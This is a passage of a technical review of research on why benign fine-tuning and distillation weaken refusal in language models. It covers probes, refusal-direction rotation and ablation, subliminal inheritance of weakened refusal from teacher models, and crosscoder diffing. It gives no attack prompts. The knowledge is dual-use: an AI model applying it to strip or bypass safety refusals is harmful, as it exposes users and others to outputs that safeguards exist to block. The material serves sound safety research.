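The signal also weakened early in training. In 22 LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at the template end had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, near its final 0.45, but attack success had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. One would expect this order if the weaker signal caused the compliance, but it would also appear if training changed the signal and the behaviour separately, at different speeds. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim.

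### How much of the signal moved and how much was lost

The team refitted the linear probe on each trained model to test whether the signal at the template end was lost or had only moved. Median retention in the models with weakened refusal rose from 0.38 to 0.67.

The trained models therefore resemble a mixture of students A and B from the previous section's worked example. A little under half of the drop came from signal that had turned to a new direction, like A's, and the refit probe recovered it. The rest resembles B's loss, because even a new linear probe could not restore the original separation. A nonlinear probe frozen on the original model retained 0.51, so some of the information may have moved into a form that linear probes miss. Cao and colleagues do not report refitting the nonlinear probe, which might recover more.

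| Test | Request end, refusal weakened | Request end, refusal kept | Template end, refusal weakened | Template end, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refit linear probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Pairs with equal word counts | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| XSTest prompts | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
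| Requests from unseen sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Control: long or short request | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

*Median retention in the experiment of Cao and colleagues. All rows after the third use frozen linear probes.*

Any training on answers alters the template end, because the model computes the first word of its answer there. The control in the last row measures this general disturbance with a probe for whether a request is long or short, which is unrelated to harm. In models that kept refusing, retention fell to 0.72 for the length signal and 0.87 for the harm signal. In models with weakened refusal, the harm signal fell further than the length signal (0.38 against 0.58). Part of the drop in the harm signal is therefore a side effect of fine-tuning in general, but the close link with refusal is specific to harm.

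On pairs with equal word counts, where length cannot help the harm probe, the results are nearly the same as on the full set.

A harder test used requests from unseen sources. The harmful requests came from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, and the harmless ones from two collections of ordinary prompts. At the request end, the models with weakened refusal retained 0.84 of the original separation, and the others retained 0.94. Recognition of harm may therefore have declined a little, and slightly more where refusal weakened. The loss was much smaller than at the template end, where retention was 0.46, and the AUROC at the request end fell by at most 0.07.

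XSTest contains safe and unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. On these prompts, retention at the template end still fell further where refusal weakened, but the contrast was smaller, at 0.80 against 0.96. It also varied between models: in OLMo-2-13B the figures were 0.50 and 1.05, while in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B retention was slightly higher where refusal had weakened. The contrast may be smaller because the original models also lean towards refusing some of the safe prompts, so training lowers the scores of both groups. The evidence for a large drop at the template end is strongest when plainly harmful requests are compared with plainly harmless ones.

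### What pretraining contributes

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between information and behaviour after deliberately harmful training. They trained six chat models on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, after which the models refused almost nothing. Frozen probes applied at the end of the prompt still had an AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995, depending on the model, layer and seed. But at their frozen thresholds, the probes classified at most 60% of requests correctly in 49 of 72 cases, when guessing would give 50%.

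The AUROCs are lower than those of Cao and colleagues partly because the test is stricter. Lee and colleagues took harmful and harmless requests from the same dataset, so the probe could not separate them by source. A classifier they trained on the words alone reached an AUROC of about 0.84, and the frozen probes beat it in 67 of the 72 cases.

Lee and colleagues then fitted probes on three base models, the versions from before any chat or safety training. These probes reached 0.907–0.944, compared with 0.946–0.976 for the chat models built on them, so most of the ability to separate harmful from harmless requests comes from pretraining. That makes it less surprising that the ability survives fine-tuning, because a few hundred or a few thousand answers would have to undo something the model learned from its whole pretraining text.

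### Overtaken or overwritten

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that refusal fails after harmless fine-tuning because a stronger signal to comply overtakes the refusal signal, which remains in place. They first gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training, which reduced the attack success rate on the HEx-PHI benchmark to zero. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 59.6%.

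To see what had changed, the team converted the activation at the first output position into word scores at every layer. They then subtracted the highest compliance-word score from the highest refusal-word score, so a positive margin means that a refusal word outscored every compliance word. In the safety-trained model, the margin became positive in the late layers. After fine-tuning, refusal words' scores still rose through the middle and late layers, but compliance words' scores rose earlier and higher.

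This is weaker evidence for a surviving refusal signal than it may seem. Output probabilities depend only on the differences between word scores, so the chance of refusal can fall even as the refusal score rises, if the scores of other words rise more. The measurement also covers only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show whether the scores of refusal words rise in response to harm or would rise for any request. Guo and colleagues also did not test a harm probe at the end of the request, as Cao and colleagues did.

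Guo and colleagues also copied activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the margin, and they conclude that the final layer is the main site of the damage. But that activation almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would restore most of the margin wherever the damage arose. Cao and colleagues' probes suggest that the damage starts earlier. At the template end, models that kept refusing and models that did not began to differ 30% to 69% of the way through the layers, and by the halfway point in five of the eight models.

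In another experiment, Guo and colleagues left the weights of the same fine-tuned model unchanged but began each answer with a fixed apology. Attack success fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. They take this as a sign that the model still represents harm. But the apology may lead to a refusal whatever the request, because text that opens with an apology usually continues that way. Running the same test on harmless requests would help to decide between these explanations. They also found that ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to zero, but this result is ambiguous in the same way as any fast recovery.

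Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) take the opposite view in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*. They report that after harmless fine-tuning, audio models, which take spoken requests, stop refusing but still detect harm. In text models, by contrast, they write that fine-tuning "overwrites both detection and refusal in a shared parameter space".

Roh and colleagues did not measure this in text-only models. They cite two earlier studies, and Cao and colleagues point out that one of these suggested forgetting as a possible cause but did not test it. Results from 138 text models, measured at the end of the request, contradict the claim about detection. The evidence fits the claim about refusal better, since the signal at the end of the template does shrink, although a refit probe still recovers about two thirds of the separation there.

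The evidence that the audio models still detect harm is also indirect. Roh and colleagues kept the audio encoder, the network that turns sound into vectors for the language model, fixed during training. The language model therefore receives the same input as before, but it may no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Inside the language model, they measured only a refusal direction, and for one of the two models they analysed, they computed it by comparing 519 refused requests with a single answered one.

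The paper's control experiment, in which both models were fine-tuned on written transcripts of the same harmless recordings, does not support a general rule about text either. In Audio Flamingo 3, attack success fell from 7.7% to 2.1% with the smallest training set, and the refusal signal stayed near its original strength. In Qwen2.5-Omni, attack success rose from 0.2% to 16.4%, and most of the refusal signal disappeared.

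### How far the results carry over to distillation

Cao and colleagues used a training method that resembles distillation, but the amount and kind of data differ. The R1-Distill models trained on about 500 times as many examples, many of them with long reasoning. s1.1-7B started from a chat model and trained on 1,000 examples, which is closer to the amount Cao and colleagues used. It lost most of its refusals after training on science problems and puzzles, whereas training on GSM8K left refusal intact in seven of the eight models. Technical subject matter alone is therefore probably not the cause. The cause may be the long reasoning traces or heavier training, but Cao and colleagues did not test a dataset of long traces.

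Distilled models can still refuse harmful requests. Two of the eight original models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, learned their chat behaviour through distillation from larger Qwen3 models, and they complied with only 3.1% and 1.4% of the harmful requests, respectively.

A more direct test used the R1-Distill models themselves. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted harm probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to the students that DeepSeek had trained from those same base models. The test used XSTest prompts, always of types absent from the probes' training data.

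The AUROC started between 0.878 and 0.931 and changed by −0.011 to +0.010. If the scores are normally distributed, this corresponds to retention of about 0.95 to 1.06, similar to what Cao and colleagues found at the end of the request with the same prompts. However, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. Directions for unrelated properties rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation seems to be a general effect of distillation. Refit probes did slightly better on all four students than the original probes did on the base models.

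These results are limited evidence that the R1-Distill models did not lose the ability to recognize harmful prompts. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the bare prompt, without a chat template, so the test did not cover the tokens at the end of the template and cannot detect a lost refusal signal. He also did not measure whether the students refused. On a second set of prompts, OR-Bench, the frozen probes again worked about as well on the students as on the base models, but they were weaker on both. The Llama probe's AUROC on the base model was only 0.669, barely above the 0.640 of a classifier that used the text alone. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 38–68% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts in the students, up from 29–42% in the base models.

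Cao and colleagues also repeated their LoRA runs on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This distilled student is the baseline, so the results measure the effect of further fine-tuning, not of distillation. At the end of the request, all 15 new versions had 1.01–1.04 times the student's separation. At the end of the template, the ratio was 0.60–0.70 after the instruction datasets, 0.80–0.89 after GSM8K and 0.97–1.03 after MedQA. The instruction datasets also caused the largest drop in seven of the eight ordinary chat models, and in most of those the drop was larger than it was here.

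The team could not relate these figures to refusal. Before the extra training, the student finished its chain of thought on 249 of the 288 harmful test requests and complied with 44% of those. After training on the instruction datasets, it almost stopped reasoning, so the judges were comparing answers written after a chain of thought with answers written without one. This student's chain of thought also starts at the template end, so the harm signal can still grow or fade before the answer.

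## The refusal direction before and after controlled distillation

Budathoki and colleagues distilled chat models that already refused harmful requests, counted the refusals the models lost, and compared the refusal direction before and after distillation. Cao and colleagues measured refusal in models trained by ordinary fine-tuning rather than distillation, and Tsatsos examined distilled models without testing whether they refused.

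### Training format and lost refusals

The teachers were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each teacher's student was a chat model from the same family with 2 or 3 billion parameters. The students made eight passes over 11,435 examples from Dolly, one of the harmless instruction datasets that Cao and colleagues used. The loss gave equal weight to Dolly's reference answers and the teacher's probabilities. All training used LoRA.

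The team distilled each student twice, once with the examples in the model's chat template and once with them as plain text under the headings "Instruction" and "Response". They then tested every student in the chat template, the format a user would encounter.

| Student | Benchmark | Original | After plain-text distillation | After chat-template distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
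| Gemma-2-2B-IT | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |

*Attack success rates reported by Budathoki and colleagues.*

Chat-template distillation did more damage in all six rows. Budathoki and colleagues suggest distilling on plain text and deploying the model in the chat template. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) had already recommended a similar approach for ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model is trained without a safety prompt and given one at deployment.

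But plain-text distillation also weakened refusal when the test used plain text. On SORRY-Bench in that format, attack success rose from 19.9% to 41.0% for Gemma, from 35.2% to 50.6% for Llama and from 44.9% to 57.7% for Qwen. Much of the apparent protection therefore comes from testing the students in the chat template, which they did not train on. They also gained less from distillation when tested in the chat template. Gemma's score for overlap with reference answers rose from 22.4 to 23.6 after plain-text distillation and to 30.2 after chat-template distillation. A student whose behaviour in the chat template has hardly changed would probably keep most of its refusals there.

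### How far the direction turned

For each model, the team subtracted the mean activation on harmless Dolly prompts from the mean on harmful SORRY-Bench prompts. All prompts used the chat template. The table compares the resulting directions by cosine similarity and projection gap.

| Student | Training format | Cosine with original direction | Angle | Gap before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Chat template | 0.53 | 58° | 368.8 → 175.6 |
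| Gemma | Plain text | 0.99 | 8° | 368.8 → 355.8 |
| Llama | Chat template | 0.75 | 41° | 20.4 → 18.5 |
| Llama | Plain text | 0.97 | 14° | 20.4 → 20.9 |
| Qwen | Chat template | 0.54 | 57° | 118.5 → 83.2 |
| Qwen | Plain text | 0.99 | 8° | 118.5 → 110.7 |

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that chat-template distillation shifts the refusal direction and reduces the student's ability to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The first claim is well supported, since the direction clearly turned in all three students.

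The second half depends on how they computed the gap, and their description is inconsistent. Their formula uses each model's own direction, which makes the gap the full distance between the two means. In the caption to their results, however, they describe it as the separation along the original model's direction. A gap along the original direction equals the full distance times the cosine, so dividing by the cosine recovers the distance:

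full distance = gap along the original direction / cosine

For Gemma this gives 175.6 / 0.53 ≈ 331, which is 90% of the original 368.8. The two descriptions lead to very different conclusions about what the chat-template students kept:

| Student | Distance kept, if the formula is right | Distance kept, if the caption is right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 48% | 90% |
| Llama | 91% | 121% |
| Qwen | 70% | 130% |

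If the formula is right, Gemma's harmful and harmless prompts moved much closer together. If the caption is right instead, nearly all of the apparent loss is rotation, and a refit probe might separate the prompts about as well as before. The formula is more explicit and probably describes the calculation, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

Even a real drop in distance does not necessarily mean information was lost, because distance doesn't account for how spread out the activations are. The drop overstates the loss if Gemma's activations contracted overall, and understates it if they became more scattered, as they did in Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models. Reporting the standard deviation along each direction would show which happened.

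### Where the measurement was taken

Budathoki and colleagues do not report which token position or layer they used for these figures. They mention the last token only for a separate plot of final-layer activations. If they also used it to compute the direction, they measured at the end of the template, where a smaller gap suggests a weaker refusal signal but does not show that the student has stopped recognising harm.

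Cao and colleagues found that recognition of harm at the end of the request remained intact after harmless fine-tuning, including on Dolly. They repeated their test with fixed difference-in-means directions computed on the original models. The refusal direction at the end of the template kept a median of 0.43 of its separation in models with weakened refusal and 0.88 in models that still refused. The harmfulness direction at the end of the request kept 1.01 in both groups. Budathoki and colleagues' student models probably still recognised harm at the end of the request too, but confirming this would require a measurement there.

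The harmless prompts also complicate the comparison because they come from the dataset used for distillation. A chat-template student was trained to answer Dolly prompts, possibly the same ones, in exactly the format of the test. Its activations on them may have moved for reasons unrelated to harm, which would also rotate the direction. A student trained on plain text was not trained on that format. Cao and colleagues also took most of their harmless requests from Dolly, but they excluded those requests from training, and the scores on them did not change. Harmless prompts from another source would give a cleaner test of the distilled students.

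The experiment also lacks a control direction for a property unrelated to harm. Tsatsos compared the rotation in the R1-Distill models with 38 such controls and found that it was not unusual. He also showed that rotation is a poor guide to how well an old probe will work. If the rotation of 30 to 35 degrees alone had weakened his frozen probes, they would have kept 82–86% of the separation available in the student, but they kept 88–98%. The direction rotated further in the chat-template students, by 41 to 58 degrees, after much less training. The difference could come from where the direction was measured, which was the end of the template for these students and the end of the bare prompt for Tsatsos.

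The choice of prompts also affects the size of the turn. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), refusal directions from random subsets of one prompt collection had a mean cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the whole collection. In the same model, a direction from different prompts had a mean cosine of only 0.70 with the reference direction. Budathoki and colleagues used the same datasets before and after distillation, so different prompts cannot explain their result, but another pair of datasets might have given a quite different angle.

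### A smaller average or fewer refusals

The mean over harmful requests includes both the requests a student refuses and those it answers. As the student refuses fewer requests, the mean can change even if the internal signal on each refused request stays the same.

A rough estimate of this effect assumes that refused requests stay at their original position and answered ones lie exactly at the harmless mean. Gemma refused about 84% of SORRY-Bench before chat-template distillation and 49% after it, so the gap would fall to 49 / 84 ≈ 58% of its original size. The measured figure is 48%, if the formula describes the calculation. Most of Gemma's drop could therefore reflect the fall in refusals without explaining it. The same calculation gives 93% for Qwen, well above the measured 70%, so something else must have changed in Qwen.

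Data on individual requests suggest that refused requests also shift towards the harmless side. Cao and colleagues use a scale on which the original model's harmless mean is 0 and its harmful mean is 1. In models with weakened refusal, the median position at the end of the template was 0.39 for the harmful requests they answered and 0.62 for those they refused. The signal had weakened in both groups, and the requests that lost the most of it were the most likely to be answered.

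### Drift over the course of training

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models on 6,659 synthetic reasoning examples and 10,000 Alpaca dialogues, a mix fairly close to capability distillation data. At several checkpoints during training, they recomputed the refusal direction at the final token of the prompt and compared it with the original. The direction turned most sharply in the first of ten epochs and kept drifting afterwards. The drift was strong in the layers near the output in all three models, but in Qwen2 it was strongest in the middle layers.

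By the end of training, average attack success had risen from 6% to 61% for Llama 2, from 6% to 71% for Llama 3 and from 19% to 69% for Qwen2. These averages cover ordinary harmful requests and four kinds of jailbreak. Any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success.

To find out whether the drift causes the loss of refusals, Du and colleagues tried to prevent it. They added a penalty to the training loss:

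L = CE + λ · Σ |r̂ · h(now) − r̂ · h(before training)|

The sum runs over all layers and all tokens of the training answers, r̂ is the original refusal direction, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty leaves activations free to change in any direction except along r̂. Applying a strong penalty early in training and then fine-tuning without it reduced final attack success to 20% for Llama 2, 38% for Llama 3 and 34% for Qwen2. The penalty did not lower accuracy on the reasoning task.

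This is better evidence of a causal link than a correlation between angles and refusal rates, because the team intervened on the direction and refusals changed. A control that penalised movement along a random direction would make it stronger, since any such penalty might limit changes to the model in general. Task accuracy did not change, which makes that explanation less likely. A mild penalty throughout training reduced attack success on Llama 3 only from 71% to 63%, so drift along this one direction may not be the whole cause.

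Du and colleagues also trained Llama 2 on GSM8K's school math problems, and the average attack success rate rose to 51%, whereas Cao and colleagues had found training on GSM8K almost harmless. The difference may come from the longer training and from the jailbreaks used in the test. On plain AdvBench requests, the mean harmfulness score rose only from 1.03 to 1.87 on a scale of 1 to 5.

### What the remaining direction still does

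Budathoki and colleagues tested whether the weakened refusal direction still affects what the student does by ablating each chat-template student's own direction on 40 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench. The share of harmful answers rose from 25% to 62.5% in Gemma and from 20% to 55% in Qwen. Incoherent output cannot explain the rise, because the judge counts incoherent answers as harmless.

Gemma and Qwen still used the direction to refuse many requests. This contradicts the strongest version of the lost-signal hypothesis, in which nothing usable remains after distillation. For requests that the students already answered before the ablation, the signal may still have been too weak or missing. The test is small, and its requests seem to have been easier to refuse than most. The Gemma student answered 25% of them before the ablation, compared with 51% of the full benchmark. The team did not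 ablate a random direction for comparison.

In Llama, the ablation reduced harmful answers from 14 to 8, but it also left nine answers incoherent. If the model had stayed coherent, any number of those nine might have been harmful, for a total between 8 and 17. That range includes both a clear fall and a rise from 14, so the result cannot show what the direction does in Llama.

The team also added the original model's direction to the students trained on plain text. Attack success fell from 15% to 5% in Llama, from 7.5% to zero in Gemma and from 12.5% to zero in Qwen. These students had lost little of their refusal direction. A more informative test would add the original direction to the chat-template students to see whether their later layers still respond to it. The test would also need to include harmless requests, because a student that refuses everything has an attack success rate of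 zero.

### Lost refusals with the geometry almost unchanged

The results for Llama after plain-text distillation do not fit Budathoki and colleagues' account. The model's attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 12.2% to 29.8%, but its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the original, and its projection gap grew slightly. This suggests that a model can lose many refusals with almost no change in its average refusal direction.

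The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the team computed the refusal direction from SORRY-Bench prompts. On SORRY-Bench, the same student's attack success rose by only 0.6 points, which is consistent with a stable direction. The HarmBench prompts were of a different kind, since another language model had written five of them for each harmful behaviour. A direction computed from those prompts might have changed more.

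The 17.6-point rise also depends on details that should matter little. The standard loss averages over the teacher's answers. With reverse KL, which averages over the student's answers, the rise nearly disappears (12.6% attack success). It disappears when the teacher receives its prompts in the chat template (11.4%) or when the student trains on the reference answers without a teacher (12.2%). One unusual training run could produce this pattern, and repeating the distillation with several random seeds would show whether it did.

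The team uses the same number to argue that weaker learning alone doesn't explain why plain-text students keep more refusals. This Llama student followed instructions less well than a student fine-tuned in the chat template without a teacher, yet it answered more HarmBench requests (29.8% against 22.5%). If the 29.8% is a fluke, the argument fails, and weaker learning remains a plausible explanation for the small changes in both refusal and geometry.

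### What the teacher contributes

Distillation adds a teacher to ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can weaken refusal without one. When Budathoki and colleagues trained Gemma only on Dolly's reference answers in the chat template, its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench reached 53.2%, compared with 51.4% with a teacher. Qwen's rates on HarmBench were 31.9% without a teacher and 30.8% with one. Llama and Gemma, however, had higher attack success rates on HarmBench with a teacher than without one, at 39.8% compared with 22.5% for Llama and 19.6% compared with 13.3% for Gemma.

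The team also gave the teacher and the student different formats. With the student in the chat template and the teacher on plain text, Gemma's attack success on SORRY-Bench was 18.3%. Changing only the student's format added just one or two points, and the large increases appeared when both models used the chat template. The team nonetheless concludes that the student's format is the main cause. Half of the training loss still came from chat-formatted Dolly answers, and training on those same answers without a teacher had raised Gemma's attack success to 53.2%. The plain-text teacher therefore seems to have prevented most of the damage, though the experiment does not show why.

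The teachers may have been fine-tuned before distillation began and become less likely to refuse as a result. Budathoki and colleagues label them "fine-tuned" in one table, where the Llama teacher's instruction-following score is 30.4. That is close to the 30.3 the same model scored after fine-tuning in the chat template, and well above the 20.2 it scored as released. For Gemma-2-9B-IT, the Gemma student's teacher, that kind of fine-tuning raised attack success on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%.

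Whether a student can inherit weakened refusal through harmless examples is the subject of an experiment by Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They weakened refusal in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to several degrees by altering the models' activations, and collected the altered models' answers to harmless prompts. Students that began as the same two models then trained on these answers. Control students trained on the unaltered teachers' answers to the same prompts. The measure of inheritance is a ratio:

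τ = (student's attack success − control student's) / (altered teacher's − unaltered teacher's)

τ measures how much of the teacher's loss of refusal the student inherited, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). On 100 harmful requests, the control students' attack success rate was 2% for Llama and 6% for Qwen. The most affected students reached 33% and 60%, for τ values of 0.32 and 0.61. Inheritance in Qwen grew steadily as the teacher became less safe, while the Llama students stayed at 5% or below until their teacher answered nearly all harmful requests.

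A second case involves safety advice rather than refusal. In *Mechanist* (2026), a teacher model gave unsafe advice about laboratory work, and a student model was trained only on the teacher's safe answers. The student answered 48.6% of laboratory-safety questions unsafely, compared with 18.3% for a student of a regular teacher and 20.3% for the untrained model.

These results suggest that a teacher can weaken a student's refusal even when every training prompt is harmless, though it is less clear how the change passes to the student. Konig and colleagues discarded repetitive and failed answers, but did not check whether the altered teachers wrote with fewer warnings or in a more eager tone, which a student could learn directly from the text. They also did not examine the students' activations, so the inherited compliance could come from a smaller refusal signal or from a newly learned behavior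 that overrides it. Their control students reveal little about how much distillation ordinarily weakens refusal, because training a model on its own answers is unlikely to change it much.

The training method may matter too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied students that pick up a teacher's favourite animal from lists of numbers. The effect depended on the size of the LoRA matrices and vanished with full fine-tuning. It also largely vanished when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a chat, differed between training and testing. Konig and colleagues trained their students with a form of LoRA, so full fine-tuning might reduce the inheritance they found. But ordinary answers carry far more of a teacher's manner than lists of numbers do, and the two kinds of transfer may work differently.

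Hidden inheritance is a less likely explanation for the R1-Distill models. Konig and colleagues limit their conclusions to teachers and students from the same family, because earlier work suggests that hidden inheritance may fail between different base models. DeepSeek's R1 has a different base model from its Llama and Qwen students. Those students could still have learned visible patterns from R1's reasoning, such as working through a problem without assessing whether to answer it.

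## Feature-by-feature comparison of models before and after reasoning training

Model diffing breaks the activations of two models into thousands of features and lists the ones that differ. Probes and refusal directions measure something that researchers chose in advance, and a cosine comparison reduces any change in refusal to a single angle. Applied to distillation, model diffing could show whether the features that produce refusals are missing from the student or still there but no longer active.

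### How a crosscoder compares two models

The main tool is the crosscoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of two models processing the same text. It learns one dictionary of features for both models, usually tens of thousands, of which only a few are active on any token. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B this way. Their crosscoder approximates each model's activation on a text x as a sum over features j:

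h(base) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ(base) + b(base)

h(chat) ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ(chat) + b(chat)

The number fⱼ(x) is how active feature j is, and it is the same in both lines. Each model has its own decoder vector dⱼ, the direction that the feature adds to that model's activation, and its own constant b. If a feature is useless for reconstructing one model, its decoder vector there should shrink towards zero. Comparing the lengths of the two vectors therefore gives a score for each feature:

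Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖))

Minder and colleagues count features that score between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, those above 0.9 as exclusive to the chat model, and those below 0.1 as exclusive to the base model. A feature whose decoder vector has length 2 in the chat model and 1 in the base model scores 0.75, so both models use it, but the chat model does so more strongly.

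Training can also alter a feature without changing this score. The decoder vector may change direction but keep its length, which the cosine between the two vectors would reveal. More importantly for refusal, the trained model may activate the same feature on different requests. The crosscoder computes only one activation for both models, so it cannot show which model was responsible. In *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) get around this by putting the activation of one version of the student into both student inputs of the crosscoder, then repeating this with the other version on the same text. If a feature is active in only one of the two runs, the student's own activation must have changed.

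### Shared features that look exclusive

Early crosscoders kept most features inactive by adding a penalty of fⱼ · (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖) per feature to the training loss. Minder and colleagues showed two ways this penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

If a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, a base decoder vector for it may add more to the penalty than it removes from the reconstruction error. Training then shrinks that vector to zero, leaving the concept in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature, because the penalty is the same for two features with one decoder vector each as for one feature with two.

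To detect both problems, the team takes a supposedly chat-only feature and finds the multiple β of it that best fits the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model and divide:

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the penalty-trained crosscoder failed this kind of test. A different training method, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It has no penalty on length and keeps only a fixed number of the most active features per batch, so splitting a concept in two takes up two of those places instead of one.

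To test whether the exclusive features affect behaviour, the team then added sets of chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the unmodified chat model's. Over the first few tokens of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed only 6%. With the penalty-trained crosscoder, ranking features by Δ did not identify the ones that mattered for closing the gap.

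Over full answers, even the better crosscoder closed only 59% of the gap with all its features together, and the part of the activations it could not reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference. A refusal mechanism could therefore be present in the model but missing from a crosscoder's dictionary.

### Refusal features in a chat model

Several refusal features appeared in the BatchTopK crosscoder for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B but not the base version. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to stereotypes about groups of people but did not activate on a request for instructions on making a weapon. A single refusal direction averages over such triggers, so measuring it alone might not show that a student model has lost one kind of refusal and kept the others.

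About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on chat template tokens. This agrees with probe evidence that refusal forms at the end of the template, and it means a crosscoder trained on plain text could miss much of what chat training added.

The base version lacks these features, so the smaller R1-Distill students, which began as base models, may never have had such features to lose.

### What happens to features during distillation

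In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) trained crosscoders on three R1-Distill-Qwen students, with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the corresponding base models. They used 200 million tokens each of R1's reasoning and general text. Most features were shared. The features most specific to the students included some for self-correction, often active on the word "wait", and some for checking a calculation. Removing groups of such features made the student less likely to write words like "wait" and "therefore", but hardly changed the base model's predictions. Amplifying a self-correction feature made the 1.5B student write 970 words instead of 289 about a trivial number sequence.

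These experiments are good evidence that the features influence the student's reasoning, but weaker evidence that distillation created them. Baek and Tegmark used the kind of penalty that produces features that falsely appear exclusive to one model. They also found base-only features that were active in the same reasoning contexts, and suggested that these only detect the word "wait". Splitting a shared feature in two would also produce a base-only feature and a student-only feature that are active in the same contexts. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) also reports features exclusive to a reasoning model, some of which make "wait" more likely and others less. Neither study is about refusal.

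Yu and colleagues found that a later stage of training neither added nor removed features. They started from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which could already reason, and ran three experiments with different teachers. Each used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the solutions and the teacher scores every token. The activation frequency of more than 98% of the frequently used features changed by less than 20%. The two larger teachers had 42 and 30 features that were mostly specific to them, and the student acquired none of these. The biggest changes were in features for words that steer the reasoning. With one teacher, a "wait" feature became 35% less frequent and a "maybe" feature 42% more frequent, which brought both close to the teacher's rates.

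If ordinary capability distillation works the same way, a refusal feature would probably survive it but be active on fewer requests. That would fit redirection, in which the refusal machinery remains but processing bypasses it, better than overwriting, in which training reuses that machinery for something else. But Yu and colleagues trained on mathematics and did not measure refusal. Their counts would also provide little evidence about a feature that is active only on harmful requests, because such requests are rare in ordinary text. Yu and colleagues also note that earlier work found new features after fine-tuning on a separate, stronger model's solutions, which is closer to how DeepSeek made the R1-Distill students.

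### A refusal feature found in only one of two unrelated models

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen3 model that DeepSeek trained by distillation. The paper's crosscoder reserves 5% of its features for each model and sets the other model's decoder vectors for those features to zero. This makes differences easier to find but produces more false alarms.

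One feature reserved for GPT-OSS-20B controls copyright refusals. Suppressing it made the model attempt to reproduce protected text, but the output was mostly inaccurate and much less coherent. Amplifying it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The feature also got the highest possible exclusivity score. To compute this score, the researchers fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer the feature, and had a language model judge whether steering with the feature had the same effect in both models.

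This result does not show that distillation removed a copyright-refusal feature from the DeepSeek student, because GPT-OSS-20B was neither its teacher nor its starting model. The Qwen3 model the student started from may never have had such a feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where exclusive features come from. They also point out that a feature can be exclusive to one model even when both models represent the concept, so the DeepSeek student may represent copyright in a way that has no direct counterpart in GPT-OSS-20B. Chance also affects which features are found. In their other comparison, of a Llama and a Qwen model, some features appeared in only two of three training runs that differed only in random seed.

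### The missing comparison

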